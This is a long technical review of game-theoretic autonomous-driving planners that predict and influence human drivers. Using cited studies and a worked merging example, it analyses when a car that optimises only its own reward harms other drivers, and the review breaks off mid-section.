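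The collisions fit this explanation but do not prove it. The human driver in these tests was simulated, and it could accurately predict what the robot car would do in the next half-second, as the pure-follower model requires. The driver's not knowing the robot's plan therefore can't be the whole cause. The planner also assumed that the driver could estimate how the next five seconds would turn out, and the simulated driver, a simple short-range optimiser, may not have done so.

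The outcome also depended on a parameter that sets how reliably the modelled driver picks the better responses. The robot car overtook when the parameter was 1 but stayed behind when it was below 0.3, because a less predictable driver was more likely to cause a collision.

The aggression also depends on the objective, as Fisac and colleagues insist. The reward in these simulations included a target speed slightly above the human driver's and a preference for being in front. Given that reward, a planner with a longer horizon will find more ways to get past, including tailgating.

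Stefansson and colleagues used almost the same method with a different reward. In a driving simulator, a person drove a car beside a platoon of four trucks, which drove about nine metres apart to reduce air resistance. The reward encouraged the trucks to keep cars from cutting in between them, but it also very heavily penalised a head-on crash between the person's car and an oncoming one. The trucks opened a wider gap when the person needed to escape an oncoming car, and discouraged cutting in at other times. With only the half-second horizon, they largely failed to distinguish between the two situations.

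### More than one human driver

All of these planners model one human driver at a time. Sadigh considers this a bigger limitation than the simple simulator or the short horizon. More computing power alone would not remove it, because it is unclear how to model several people who all react to one another as well as to the robot car.

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem. Fisac and colleagues considered only pairs of vehicles to keep the computation manageable. In the truck platoon, only the truck directly behind the human-driven car planned for the interaction.

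A leader-follower model of many vehicles also needs an order of play. If the vehicles choose one after another, three have six possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. *Who Plays First?* (2024) presents an algorithm that searches for the order with the best total result for the group, and tests it on air traffic control, swarms of small drones and a fleet of delivery trucks. In the merging example, the two rewards add up to −1 if the robot car chooses first and 0 if the human driver does, so such an algorithm would have the human choose first.

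The method suits a fleet with a single operator, who can tell each vehicle when to choose, but on a public road nobody assigns the order in which drivers choose.

### When nobody has agreed who leads

If two drivers both believe they are going first, each expects the other to give way. *Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) calls this a *conflict* and illustrates it with a lane change. One driver moves across expecting the other to yield, while the other keeps going expecting the first to wait. Without direct communication, the drivers cannot agree on their roles beforehand.

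In the merging example, the robot car would choose a = 2 and the human driver would choose b = 0. The robot car's reward would be −2 and the human driver's −4, which is worse for both than under any of the three orders in the table.

Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tried this with one-tenth-scale cars at a small crossing. At least every tenth of a second, each car compared a few constant accelerations over the next 1.5 seconds. When one car was the leader and the other the follower, the leader went first. The cars collided when both were leaders and stopped when both were followers.

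Simultaneous play also failed to determine which car went first when the two started in matching positions. Both gave way and then stayed where they were. Starting one car 20 centimetres closer to the crossing was enough to make one go before the other. The merging example avoids this standstill because it has only one simultaneous-play equilibrium.

Kataria and colleagues report that the conflict between two leaders ended safely in simulation, with one car yielding. They blame the real collision on noisy estimates of position and speed. But in their simulation results, the centres of the two cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other. A one-tenth-scale car is roughly 40 centimetres long, so the simulated cars would apparently have collided too.

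In ordinary traffic, people seem to use more than one order of play. Li, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Game Wisely*, examined 11,879 encounters between pairs of vehicles in six datasets of real driving. They identified when each vehicle's speed first differed from what the road alone would explain by more than 0.3 metres per second for at least 0.4 seconds. They counted an encounter as concurrent if the two vehicles' changes began within 0.4 seconds of each other. In merges, 44–59% of encounters were concurrent, depending on the dataset, and 34–48% had a clear order. In the rest, usually only one vehicle measurably changed its speed.

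When there was an order, the vehicles kept to it in 80–100% of cases across all types of encounter. Li and colleagues take this as support for using leader-follower models in some encounters and simultaneous-play models in others.

The support for leader-follower models is weaker than it looks, because the vehicle that changes speed first is not necessarily the leader as the 2016 planner defines it. A driver who brakes early to let someone in changes speed first but is still giving way. A change by one vehicle also often produces no response in the other. Li and colleagues found a new response in about 41% of the cases they could assess, and that figure leaves out cases where the second vehicle did not respond at all. About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds, which is fast for a person to notice a change and act on it. Some of these drivers may have been anticipating the other vehicle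 or reacting to something else on the road.

### Working out who leads

If the order varies, a planner can try to infer it during the encounter. *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) does this for a robot arm and a person moving objects in the same small workspace. The planner finds several simultaneous-play equilibria, some of which let the robot finish first and others the person. It then estimates which one the person is following, based on their movements so far and a social norm that whoever has the shorter clear path goes first.

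The comparison included a "selfish" planner that always picked the equilibrium with the lowest cost for the robot, assuming the person would avoid a collision. A planner can therefore favour the robot without formally moving first, by choosing among equilibria. With simulated people who were defensive, selfish or norm-following, the planner that inferred the equilibrium had less than half as many collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner.

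A planner can also try to change who leads. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, simulated a robot car and a human driver approaching a junction where whoever reaches the line first has priority. In their model, a leader intends to go ahead and a follower intends to yield, but a driver can switch roles after seeing what the other car does. The robot car uses the driver's movements to update its estimate of how likely the driver is to be in each role. When planning, it also considers how its own movements might persuade the driver to switch.

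Without this planning, a human driver who started as leader went first in all 1,000 runs. With it, the robot car went first in 87.8% of runs. No run in either set had a collision, although the simulated driver followed the same role-switching model that the planner used for its predictions.

The result depended heavily on the planner's assumed probability that the driver would switch. In these runs, the driver always switched when the robot car appeared to be leading. When the planner assumed a probability of 0.98 instead of 1, the robot car went first in 78.9% of runs, and at 0.95 it never went first. He and colleagues attribute the sudden drop to a safety rule that limited the predicted chance of a violation to 2%. Overestimating the probability of switching had much less effect on who went first. When the driver switched only 30% of the time and the planner assumed 100%, the robot car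 still went first in 78.1% of runs, again without a collision.

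## Do real drivers respond as the planner predicts?

Most of the human drivers discussed so far were simulated, and some followed the same model that the planner used to predict them. Sadigh et al. (2016) also tested their planner on people, and the robot car shifted people's driving behaviour in the planned direction. But a planner that merges by relying on other drivers to brake also has to predict how hard they will brake.

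### Ten people in a simulator

Sadigh et al. recruited ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience, who drove a car in a two-dimensional simulator using a steering wheel and pedals. Each of three scenarios compared two versions of the robot car. The control version's reward, for going fast and avoiding collisions, was much like the one learned from human driving. The experimental version's reward added a term for something the human driver should do, and the planner had to work out how to bring it about.

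To make people slow down, Sadigh et al. gave the robot car a penalty on the human driver's squared speed. The cars began in separate lanes, and the robot car merged in front of the person. People's squared speed was significantly lower than in the control condition (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001), where it kept rising.

The extra term for making people change lanes rewarded the robot car when the human-driven car was further left or, in another version, further right. The robot car started ahead of the person in the same lane and straddled two lanes, and people steered round it into the third (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001). In both versions, people moved further in the intended direction than in the control.

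At a junction, the extra term rewarded the robot car if the human driver crossed first. The robot car backed up slightly, and significantly more people crossed first than with the control version (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

These effects are very large for such a small study, but the analysis apparently treated repeated measurements of the same person as separate evidence. In the test of slowing down, the second number in brackets is 160, but it would be 9 if each of the ten people had counted once per version. The results are therefore stronger evidence about these ten people than about drivers in general.

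Sadigh also plotted a simulated driver who followed the planner's model exactly. The real drivers' speeds moved towards that ideal line but did not match it, and Sadigh concludes that the robot car could influence people as intended without a perfect model of them. That seems right for these three tasks, but any movement in the right direction counted as success, so a planner that mispredicted how *much* people slow down could also have passed.

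The control condition is also not entirely clear. Dragan describes the baseline as a car that treats the person as an obstacle, while the thesis describes a car with a different reward. If the thesis is right, the study shows that rewarding the planner for an effect produces that effect, but not that predicting people's reactions helps a car with ordinary goals.

The case closest to a selfish merge is the one where the robot car is told only to reach its destination quickly. On Sadigh and colleagues' poster, the car merges ahead of the human driver, expecting the driver to brake. The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, reports that planning this way is more efficient than treating the person as a moving obstacle. However, the thesis introduces this case among the tests with a simulated driver, and its results from real people cover only the three effects the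 car was asked to produce.

The simulator may also have affected how people responded. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) compares the 2016 test environment to a video game seen from above. People in it feel no motion or danger, and approaching cars do not grow larger in their field of view. It is unclear which way this biases the result. Someone with nothing at stake might refuse to brake for a merging car, or might let it in because losing a few seconds does not matter to them.

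### How much braking does the plan need?

In the merging example, the planner assumes the human driver brakes by half the cut-in, b = a/2, so it chooses a = 2. If the driver actually brakes by b = s·a, where s is the driver's response slope, the robot car's reward is a − a²(1 − s)². The table compares the bold plan, a = 2, with the cautious plan, a = 1/2, which the planner would choose if it expected no braking.

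| Real response slope s | Robot car's reward, bold plan | Robot car's reward, cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (as assumed) | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0 (no braking) | −2 | 0.25 |

The bold plan pays only if the real slope is above about 0.37.

The robot car also risks losing four times as much as it stands to gain by choosing the bold plan over the cautious one. It gains 0.56 if the driver responds as predicted and loses 2.25 if the driver does not respond. If some drivers respond exactly as predicted and the rest ignore the robot car, the bold plan does better on average only when more than four in five respond.

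The 2016 study established the direction of drivers' response, but the planner's choice depends on how large that response is. A slope reliably above zero is therefore not enough to decide whether the robot car should cut in deeply.

### The driver model in recorded traffic

Siebinga and colleagues tested the driver model without a robot car. They rebuilt it from the 2016 paper's equations and open-source code and applied it to HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The drivers did not know about the recording, so they had no reason to drive differently.

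Siebinga and colleagues took 5,581 single-lane changes to the left from these recordings. They left out moves to the right because German drivers mostly make those to obey the keep-right rule, which the model's reward doesn't include. For each lane change, they used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the driver's reward weights, then ran a simulated driver with those weights from the same starting position. The simulated driver was also given the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles, which made the test about as easy as possible for the model.

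The learning step found no usable weights for 2,302 of the lane changes (41%). In nearly all of these cases, the search seemed to be moving toward weights that *reward* a driver for straying from the desired speed. Siebinga and colleagues did not know the drivers' desired speeds, so they used each driver's highest recorded speed. They suggest that this kind of speed feature may not suit real traffic, though forcing its weight to be negative might have made some of the fits succeed.

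Of the 3,279 simulated drivers that remained, 40.2% changed lanes as the person had done, and 18.1% stayed behind the vehicle in front. The rest hit another vehicle (26.7%) or left the road (15.0%), which none of the real drivers had done. If the failed fits count as failures, the model reproduced under a quarter of the lane changes.

The simulated drivers that did change lanes did so later than people do, with less time left before they would have hit the vehicle ahead. Those that stayed in their lane tailgated, whereas people's following distance drifts around a comfortable gap.

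Some of the failures may come from the set-up. The simulated drivers looked only five video frames ahead, a fifth of a second, which gave them little reason to start a lane change until it was nearly too late. They also had to drive for the whole recording, about 14 seconds on average, so small errors could build up, whereas a planner that replans can correct its prediction after every step. The people in the recordings were reacting to ordinary traffic, so the test does not measure how they would respond to a robot car cutting in.

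Still, the model performed badly even in the situations it had learned from. Siebinga and colleagues point out that a planner may be able to work safely with a poor driver model, but that its designers have to establish how much error the planner can tolerate.

One way to limit the damage is to use the elaborate model only when it matters. Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning*, gave a simulated robot car several driver models. The simplest assumed that the person would keep the same speed and heading, and a more complex one included the robot car's influence on the person. The car switched models whenever the estimated gain in reward justified the extra computing. It did about as well as a car that always used the best model, with far less computation. But the method assumes that the car earns more reward on average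 with the more complex models, and the motorway results give some reason to check that first.

### How small an error can cause a crash?

*Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) presents a way to work out how much error a planner can tolerate. The method, called *falsification*, searches for a case that proves the planner unsafe. It keeps the robot car's plan fixed and assumes that the driver's true reward differs from the learned one by less than some amount δ, whatever happens on the road. It then looks for the behaviour by such a driver that would be worst for the robot car.

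There are infinitely many possible true rewards, but the search does not have to go through them. Sadigh and colleagues prove that it only has to consider driver plans u_H that satisfy

R_H(u_H) > R_H* − 2δ

where R_H is the learned reward and R_H* is its value for the plan that the planner predicted. The factor of 2 is there because the learned reward may overrate the predicted plan by nearly δ and underrate another plan by nearly δ. The proof also works in reverse. Given any plan that satisfies the condition, one can construct a true reward that makes it the driver's best option, by adding δ to the learned reward of that plan and subtracting δ from the learned reward of every other.

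In the merging example, the robot car chooses a = 2 and predicts b = 1, which gives the driver a reward of −2. If the driver brakes by some other amount b, the reward is −2 − 2(b − 1)², so the condition becomes (b − 1)² < δ. An error of 0.01 in the reward therefore means the predicted braking can be off by up to 0.1. If δ is about 0.17, the driver might brake by as little as 0.59, and the robot car would gain nothing by merging. If δ is just over 1, the driver might not brake at all.

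A small error in the reward allows a much larger error in the predicted braking because the reward is nearly flat around its peak. A driver who brakes a little less than the ideal amount gets almost the same reward, so even a well-fitted reward cannot determine exactly how hard that driver will brake.

Sadigh and colleagues ran the search on two simulated driving scenarios. In both, the cars stayed clear of each other when the human driver followed the learned reward, and a slightly different driver could cause a collision. The collision became possible at δ = 0.11 in one scenario and at δ = 0.025 in the other. (These figures depend on the scale of the reward, so they cannot be compared with those for the merging example.)

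A designer must estimate δ for real people to judge whether errors of that size are realistic. Sadigh and colleagues propose showing people pairs of trajectories and asking which they prefer. Suppose the learned reward scores trajectory B higher than trajectory A by some margin, but a person prefers A. The errors in the two scores must differ by more than that margin. With enough answers, the designer can estimate how the errors are distributed and choose a bound that covers most of them. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the way people like to see a car driven may not be the way they drive.

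The worst case is also very pessimistic, because it includes drivers whose reward spikes at the one plan that causes a crash. Probably nobody drives like that. A collision found this way shows that the planner has no safety guarantee at that δ, but gives little indication of how often such a crash would happen.

### Testing the driver first

A planner can also try to find out what kind of driver it faces before it commits. Suppose half the drivers in the merging example brake as predicted, and the other half are looking at their phones and do not brake. A planner that cannot tell them apart does best with a = 0.8, for an average reward of 0.4. If it could tell them apart, it would choose a = 2 for the attentive drivers and a = 1/2 for the distracted ones, raising its average reward to 0.625.

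The planner with an attentive and a distracted driver model can learn which one fits by provoking a reaction. Sadigh added a term to its reward:

λ(H(p_t) − H(p_{t+1}))

Here p_t stands for the probabilities the planner assigns to the two driver types at step t. H is their entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one type has probability 1 and highest when both are equally likely. The term therefore rewards the robot car for actions that reduce this uncertainty, and λ sets the weight of this reward relative to the car's other aims.

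Sadigh tested this on eight people aged 21 to 26, in the same kind of simulator. In some runs they watched the road and tried to avoid collisions, and in others they played a game on a phone. The robot car probed them by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or inching into a junction. A passive version had no extra term and updated its probabilities from whatever it observed.

On average, the planner gave a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when people were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted. The probing version was significantly more accurate than the passive version for both groups, because attentive and distracted people drive much alike when nothing is happening in front of them. When the probing car inferred that the person was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply or, at the junction, stopped and even reversed to make room.

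Speed preferences pose a similar problem. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a planner that never provoked a reaction assumed the human driver wanted to go only as fast as the robot car. A probing planner could identify drivers who wanted to go faster than a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, and then slow down in front of them so that they changed lanes.

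Probing can even look considerate. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the robot car slowed down and moved aside to test whether the driver beside it intended to merge. The driver finished the merge sooner than with a passive car, although the robot car's reward gave it no reason to help.

More often, though, the other driver shares the risk of the test. Braking to find out whether the driver behind is paying attention could cause a crash if they are looking at a phone. Sadigh reports that during these experiments the robot car's ordinary reward, which balanced safety against reaching a goal, was not good enough. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the human-driven car or hit it, and in others it left the road.

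Two driver types may also be too few for a merge. Sadigh notes that an attentive driver may respond to a nudge by slowing down or speeding up, depending on how aggressive they are. Only a driver who slows down will let the robot car in.

### Drivers who learn

Even an accurate driver model can go out of date as drivers learn how the robot car reacts. In the merging example, a driver who brakes for the bold plan gets −2. A driver who refuses to brake gets −4 if the robot car carries on, but only −1/4 if it backs off to a = 1/2. Refusing is risky the first time, but it becomes more attractive once the driver has seen the robot car back off.

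In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people adapt in this way. Their robot car used the leader-follower planner, with a reward for slowing the human driver down and a penalty for collisions. Each participant met it 36 times, 12 each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten people drove in a simulator with a wheel and pedals. Another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and choosing what to do from a list. Everyone earned points for making progress, staying on the road and not crashing.

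People yielded at first, but less so over repeated encounters. Online participants passed the robot car significantly more often in their final encounter than in their first (Z = −5.798, p < 0.001). Their behaviour did not change significantly at the roundabout, where they rarely yielded to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. The ten drivers in the simulator got significantly further along the road in their final encounter than in their first, in all three settings.

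Practice alone could produce such a trend, so Sagheb and colleagues had participants practise without any robot cars until they reached expert-level scores. That helps, but it does not rule out that people got better at driving around other cars in general, since the study had no second robot car for comparison. The robot car's aim was also almost the exact opposite of the participants', and Sadigh had already conceded that the model would not work well in adversarial situations. (Then again, the 2016 study had used much the same aim when it got people to slow down.)

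Drivers may well meet 36 robot cars that run the same software, though few will meet the same car 36 times. If those cars all back off in the same way, drivers can learn from one what to expect from the next.

Sagheb and colleagues proposed making the robot less predictable and tested this with a drone that crossed a room while 11 people walked back and forth carrying blocks. The standard drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between giving way early and giving way late, which left people unsure whether it was trying to avoid them. Over 25 encounters with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing away. The standard drone backed away more in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

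This may be acceptable for a small drone in a laboratory, but on a road, a car would keep its influence by making other drivers doubt whether it will avoid hitting them. Drivers who cannot predict a car also have more trouble staying out of its way, and the fixed-plan assumption, under which the human driver knows what the robot car will do, would be even less accurate.

A more promising approach is to predict how drivers learn. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) treat the driver's strategy as a hidden quantity that changes in response to what the robot car does. The planner estimates both the current strategy and how it is changing, so it can account for the possibility that cutting in today may make the same driver less willing to brake tomorrow. The 2016 planner is a special case in which the strategy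 never changes. In a driving simulator study with 20 people, the new approach maintained its influence across more than 25 encounters better than existing methods did. The researchers also warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may make them drive more aggressively, which would affect everyone else on the road.

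## When does optimising only the robot's own reward harm other drivers?

Sagheb and colleagues' warning concerns drivers who have met many robot cars, but a single merge can already cost the other driver something. A robot car that optimises only its own reward does the most harm when four conditions hold together:

- The two parties want outcomes that conflict.
- The robot car's reward leaves out the human driver's losses.
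- The planner predicts that the human driver will give way, so avoiding a collision becomes that driver's job.
- The robot car can commit to its plan first.

In the merging example, the harm disappears completely only if there is no conflict. Removing any one of the other conditions greatly reduces the harm.

### What the other driver can lose

The most common loss is probably delay, and it can be tiny. In the full lane described earlier, where cars travel at 15 metres per second, a driver who widens the gap by the missing 5 metres over five seconds arrives a third of a second later.

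If the robot car leaves that driver only two seconds, the driver has to brake at 2.5 metres per second squared to open the same 5 metres, and slows to 10 metres per second. With one second, the driver would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. So the same merge can lead to gentle braking, hard braking or a crash, depending on how much time the robot car gives the driver.

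A driver can also lose priority. The planner from He et al. got the human driver to give up the right of way at a junction. The planner had to keep the cars at least one and a half car lengths apart with high probability, so the driver lost their turn, and probably some time, but did not crash.

Some of the harm is risk, because a merge that leaves a small gap may end well nearly every time but still leaves less room for a mistake by either driver. A robot car can also force other drivers to speed up, as well as to brake. When Fisac and colleagues tested their two-second planner behind a simulated driver who knew its plan, the robot car sped up, expecting the driver to go faster to avoid a collision. The driver did, but the robot car stayed behind, so it gained little by pushing.

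People may also drive differently around cars they distrust. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant called the automated cars "aggressive, reckless" and the human-driven one normal. Seven of 13 participants said they reacted more conservatively to the other cars, for example by keeping a larger distance, while five said they took the initiative. These are self-reports from a few people, but they suggest that some drivers give an aggressive car more room.

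### How much does the prediction add?

In the merging example, a robot car that assumes the human driver won't respond to it chooses a = 1/2. The driver does respond, braking by b = 1/4. The robot car's reward is then 7/16 and the human driver's is −1/8, compared with 1 and −2 under the nested planner.

Switching to the nested planner therefore raises the robot car's reward by 9/16 and lowers the human driver's by 15/8, more than three times as much. This ratio assumes that a point of reward is worth the same to both, which doesn't follow from the formulas. Even without that assumption, the physical effects are bad for the driver, because the cut-in, the braking and the leftover mismatch between them all become four times as large.

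Half of the human driver's loss of 2 comes from braking, and the other half from the danger that remains. The robot car bears the same danger, so its planner takes the risk of a crash into account. The robot car accepts that risk in exchange for two units of progress, none of which goes to the human driver.

On Sadigh and colleagues' poster, the car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind the driver instead of ahead. So *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* is describing the robot car's efficiency when it calls the nested planner "more efficient".

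Sadigh notes that in the user study, the people whom the robot car slowed down did not travel as far forward as in the control condition, which for them was a delay.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

Optimising only the robot's own reward can harm other drivers when the robot and the human are rewarded for conflicting outcomes. In the merging example, any cut-in makes the human driver worse off. Fisac and colleagues' simulated highway had a similar conflict, since both cars' rewards included a preference for the left lane.

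Now suppose the human driver wants to move into the lane that the robot car is leaving, and each unit of cut-in is worth k to that driver:

R_H = ka − b² − (a − b)²

The new term doesn't depend on b, so the driver still brakes by a/2 and the planner still chooses a = 2. The driver's reward is now 2k − 2. At k = 1 the driver neither gains nor loses, and at k = 2 the robot car's selfish choice is also the cut-in the driver would have picked.

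Drivers in real merges often have both shared and competing interests. Bansal and colleagues studied two cars in neighbouring lanes that each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended. Each driver benefits when the other changes lanes, but they may still compete over who goes ahead.

**Losses left out of the reward.** A planner could make the same prediction about braking but maximise R_R + R_H instead of R_R alone. It would choose a = 2/3, giving the robot car a reward of 5/9 and the human driver −2/9. The human driver loses a ninth as much as under the selfish plan, and the robot car still does better than the 7/16 it gets with the obstacle planner. This supports Fisac and colleagues' view that predicting reactions does not by itself make a car aggressive. They also mention a narrower remedy, penalising the robot car for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly.

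Bansal and colleagues show most clearly how the human driver becomes responsible for giving way to avoid a collision. In their reward, a car loses 10 points for a collision and earns at most 1 point per step for being in its target lane. The plan covers six one-second steps, so a car can earn at most 6 points from its lane, and a predicted driver would never accept a collision to get there. Apart from the collision penalty, the robot car's reward depends only on its own position.

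The planner can therefore choose its own best route and rely on the predicted driver to stay clear whenever that is possible. Bansal and colleagues conclude that, for this task, the nested planner behaves like one that controls both cars and optimises only the robot car's reward.

That conclusion depends on collisions being all or nothing. In the merging example, danger comes in degrees, and the human driver removes only half of it. A planner that controlled both cars would set b = a, which removes all the danger, and cut in as far as the road allowed. The selfish nested planner stops at a = 2 because the human driver won't brake hard enough to remove all the danger.

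If the planner no longer predicts that the driver will give way, it chooses a = 1/2 again and the driver's loss falls from 2 to 1/8. Lower confidence in the driver model, which kept Fisac and colleagues' robot car from overtaking, weakens that prediction without removing it.

In the comparison of the three orders, the human driver's loss was largest when the robot went first. It fell to 1/2 when neither party went first and to 1/4 when the human driver did.

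Going first works only if the other driver reacts. Kataria and colleagues tested a small robot car as the leader at a crossing with a vehicle that kept a constant speed regardless of what the robot did. The robot gave way because the predicted penalty for a collision outweighed the benefit of going. A planner that keeps replanning can therefore abandon a selfish plan if it detects in time that the other car isn't yielding.

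### Harm on request and harm as a by-product

A robot car can slow a driver down because its designer asked for that, or because doing so helps the car get where it is going. Sadigh and colleagues list both purposes for the same manoeuvre, merging in front of a human driver. The driver behind probably couldn't tell which purpose the merge served.

The penalty on the human driver's squared speed is an example of *requested* harm. In the merging example, a designer could request harder braking by adding b to the robot car's reward:

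R_R = a + b − (a − b)²

The planner then chooses a = 3, the driver brakes by 3/2, and the driver's reward falls to −4.5. If the designer also deletes the progress term a, the robot car gains nothing from being in the lane, but it still cuts in by a = 1 to make the driver brake.

*By-product* harm can occur without such a term, as it did in the original example, where the planner was only trying to make progress safely. Bansal and colleagues argue that the nested method works well when the designer writes the desired human behaviour into the reward. But they consider it more intuitive to write a reward for the car's own goals, and they expect such a reward to produce selfish behaviour.

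By-product harm is probably the more important problem on real roads, because designers have much more reason to reward a car for arriving on time than for slowing other drivers down. The evidence from people is weaker for this kind of harm, though, because the 2016 user study tested only effects that the robot was explicitly rewarded for.

A designer can find requested harm by reading the robot's reward function and remove it by deleting the term that rewards it. By-product harm has no such term, so the designer has to add something, such as a weighted term for the human driver's reward.

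The driver's braking is a by-product in terms of the designer's objective, but the plan depends on it. If the driver did not brake, a = 2 would give the robot car a reward of −2, and the planner would never choose it.

### Why the most accommodating driver can fare worst

Some drivers will never brake to let another car in, as Sadigh observes, and others would gladly make space. To represent this, let c be how much the human driver dislikes braking:

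R_H = −c·b² − (a − b)²

The driver's best response is now b = a/(1 + c), and the nested planner chooses a = (1 + c)²/(2c²). The last column of the table gives the human driver's reward when the robot car treats that driver as an obstacle and chooses a = 1/2.

| Dislike of braking, c | Nested planner's cut-in a | Braking b | Robot car's reward | Human driver's reward | Human driver's reward, obstacle planner |
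|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.56 | −0.84 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.13 |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.25 | −6.75 | −0.08 |

Drivers who mind braking less lose less with the obstacle planner but more with the nested planner. A driver who brakes readily removes more of the danger for each unit of cut-in, so the nested planner makes the robot cut in further. The driver loses more from the extra cut-in than they gain from minding braking less. The driver with c = 1/2 brakes eight times as hard as the driver with c = 2, but is still left with twice the mismatch.

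This happens only if the planner can tell drivers apart. The basic 2016 planner used one set of weights for all drivers. If it assumed c = 1 and chose a = 2 each time, the three drivers would get −2.67, −2 and −1.33, and the most accommodating driver would again do best. Better estimates of individual drivers usually make a planner safer, but they also let a selfish planner take more from the driver who gives way most easily.

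The model also puts no limit on how far the robot car can cut in. If a = 2 were a complete lane change and the robot car could go no further, the most accommodating driver would get −1.33 while the middle driver still got −2. The reversal therefore depends on the robot car being able to take more than that, such as a smaller gap or another place in the queue.

Where it does hold, a driver can gain by seeming more stubborn. A driver with c = 1 who convinces the planner that c = 2 faces a cut-in of only 1.125 and gets a reward of −0.63 instead of −2.

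The model of He and colleagues includes an especially accommodating driver, the *follower*. The follower considers the worst thing the other car might do in response to each plan, and picks the plan whose worst case is least bad. The *leader* assumes it is facing such a driver and goes ahead. This caution is sensible for the follower, but it also makes going ahead attractive to the leader.

### The case for assertive merging

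Sadigh describes these planners' actions as more assertive, more efficient and "in many settings safer". This view has considerable merit, since the overcautious cars that Dragan describes, which never get to merge, also hold up everyone behind them.

In Kataria and colleagues' tests with small cars, this happened even when the way was clear. In one test, the other vehicle approached the crossing fast and then braked. The robot car stayed stopped when it was the follower or when both cars chose at the same time. It went once the crossing was free only when it was the leader.

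In the merging example, the bolder merge can produce more total gain than loss if other cars are waiting behind the robot car. If three cars are waiting and each gains as much as the robot car, the four gains of 9/16 add up to 2.25, more than the human driver's loss of 1.875. However, the cars behind the human driver may also have to brake, and the waiting cars might benefit just as much from a gentler merge.

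People also merge assertively. Fisac and colleagues open their paper with a human driver who squeezes past a truck and cuts in at the last second, leaving the driver in the other lane to brake or close the gap. A robot car that did the same would be no worse than the merging driver, but that is a low standard. Copying human drivers would also mean copying those who slow down to let others in.

The merging example supports some assertiveness. Total reward is highest when the robot cuts in by 2/3, slightly further than the obstacle planner's 1/2. With the accommodating driver (c = 1/2), the cut-in that maximises total reward is 1.125, so the obstacle planner cuts in much too little. With the reluctant driver (c = 2), it is 0.45, so even the obstacle planner cuts in slightly too far.

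In all three cases, the selfish planner cuts in between 2.5 and 4 times as far as is best for the two cars together. If progress is worth p per unit to the robot car instead of 1, and c = 1, the jointly best cut-in is 2p/3 and the selfish one is 2p. A robot car in a hurry should cut in further, but the selfish planner still cuts in three times as far as it should.

Influence can also help the other driver. Dragan notes that the person could cross more safely when the robot car backed up at the junction. The same method produced both this benefit and the harm, and both were requested.

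The safety argument is more mixed. Sadigh's car avoids merging in front of a driver it senses is distracted, which should prevent some of the worst outcomes. But it still merges in front of attentive drivers, who have to brake. Sun and colleagues, who want cars to be more courteous, accept that cutting in or inching forward is "good sometimes" but object to seeing it all the time. That seems about right, since some merges disrupt the other driver much more than others.

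### When is a selfish plan harmless?

A selfish plan u_R* does no harm, compared with some alternative plan u_0, if the human driver ends up at least as well off:

R_H(u_R*, u_H*(u_R*)) ≥ R_H(u_0, u_H*(u_0))

In the simplest case, the condition holds because the gap is big enough. If the cars in the next lane are 80 metres apart, the robot car can merge in the middle, and the driver behind does best by carrying on as before. The planner is just as selfish as in dense traffic, but its merge doesn't make that driver worse off. The condition also holds when both drivers want the same thing, as in the version of the example with k = 1 or more.

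In a full lane, almost any merge fails this test if the alternative is the robot car staying where it is. A designer would have to allow a small loss, such as the third of a second in the gentle merge, or choose a different alternative. The choice of alternative matters because a robot car can look helpful just by moving if the alternative is that it blocks the driver's way.

The planner can run this check before it moves by comparing the two values, since it already predicts the human driver's response and has an estimate of R_H. But the check is only as accurate as that estimate, and it covers only one driver, so a merge could pass even if cars further back have to brake hard.

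## How did a selfish robot compare with a considerate one in tests with people?

In the merging example, the human driver loses more from a selfish plan than the robot car gains. Bansal and colleagues tested a planner with people in a simple driving simulator, at several degrees of selfishness. People merged sooner when the planner considered both drivers' goals than when it considered only the robot car's reward, and the robot car seemed to do at least as well by its own measure. It is less clear whether this is evidence against the 2016 planner, because the experiment used a stand-in for it.

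### Swapping lanes

In their task, two cars start side by side on a two-lane road, and each must move into the other's lane before the road ends. Drivers face the same problem where a motorway entrance comes just before an exit. At each step a car can accelerate, brake, hold its speed, steer left or steer right. It then collects a reward:

- −10 if the cars collide
- 0.7 + 0.3e^(−d) if it is in its goal lane, where d measures the distance from the lane's centre on a scale from 0 to 1
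- 0 if it is still in the other lane

Each step in the goal lane earns a reward between 0.81 and 1, so a car earns more the sooner it gets there. The planner assumes that the human driver has the same kind of reward for the opposite lane. Sadigh et al. had estimated a driver's reward from recordings, but here the researchers specified one by hand.

The planner then looks for the pair of plans with the highest joint reward:

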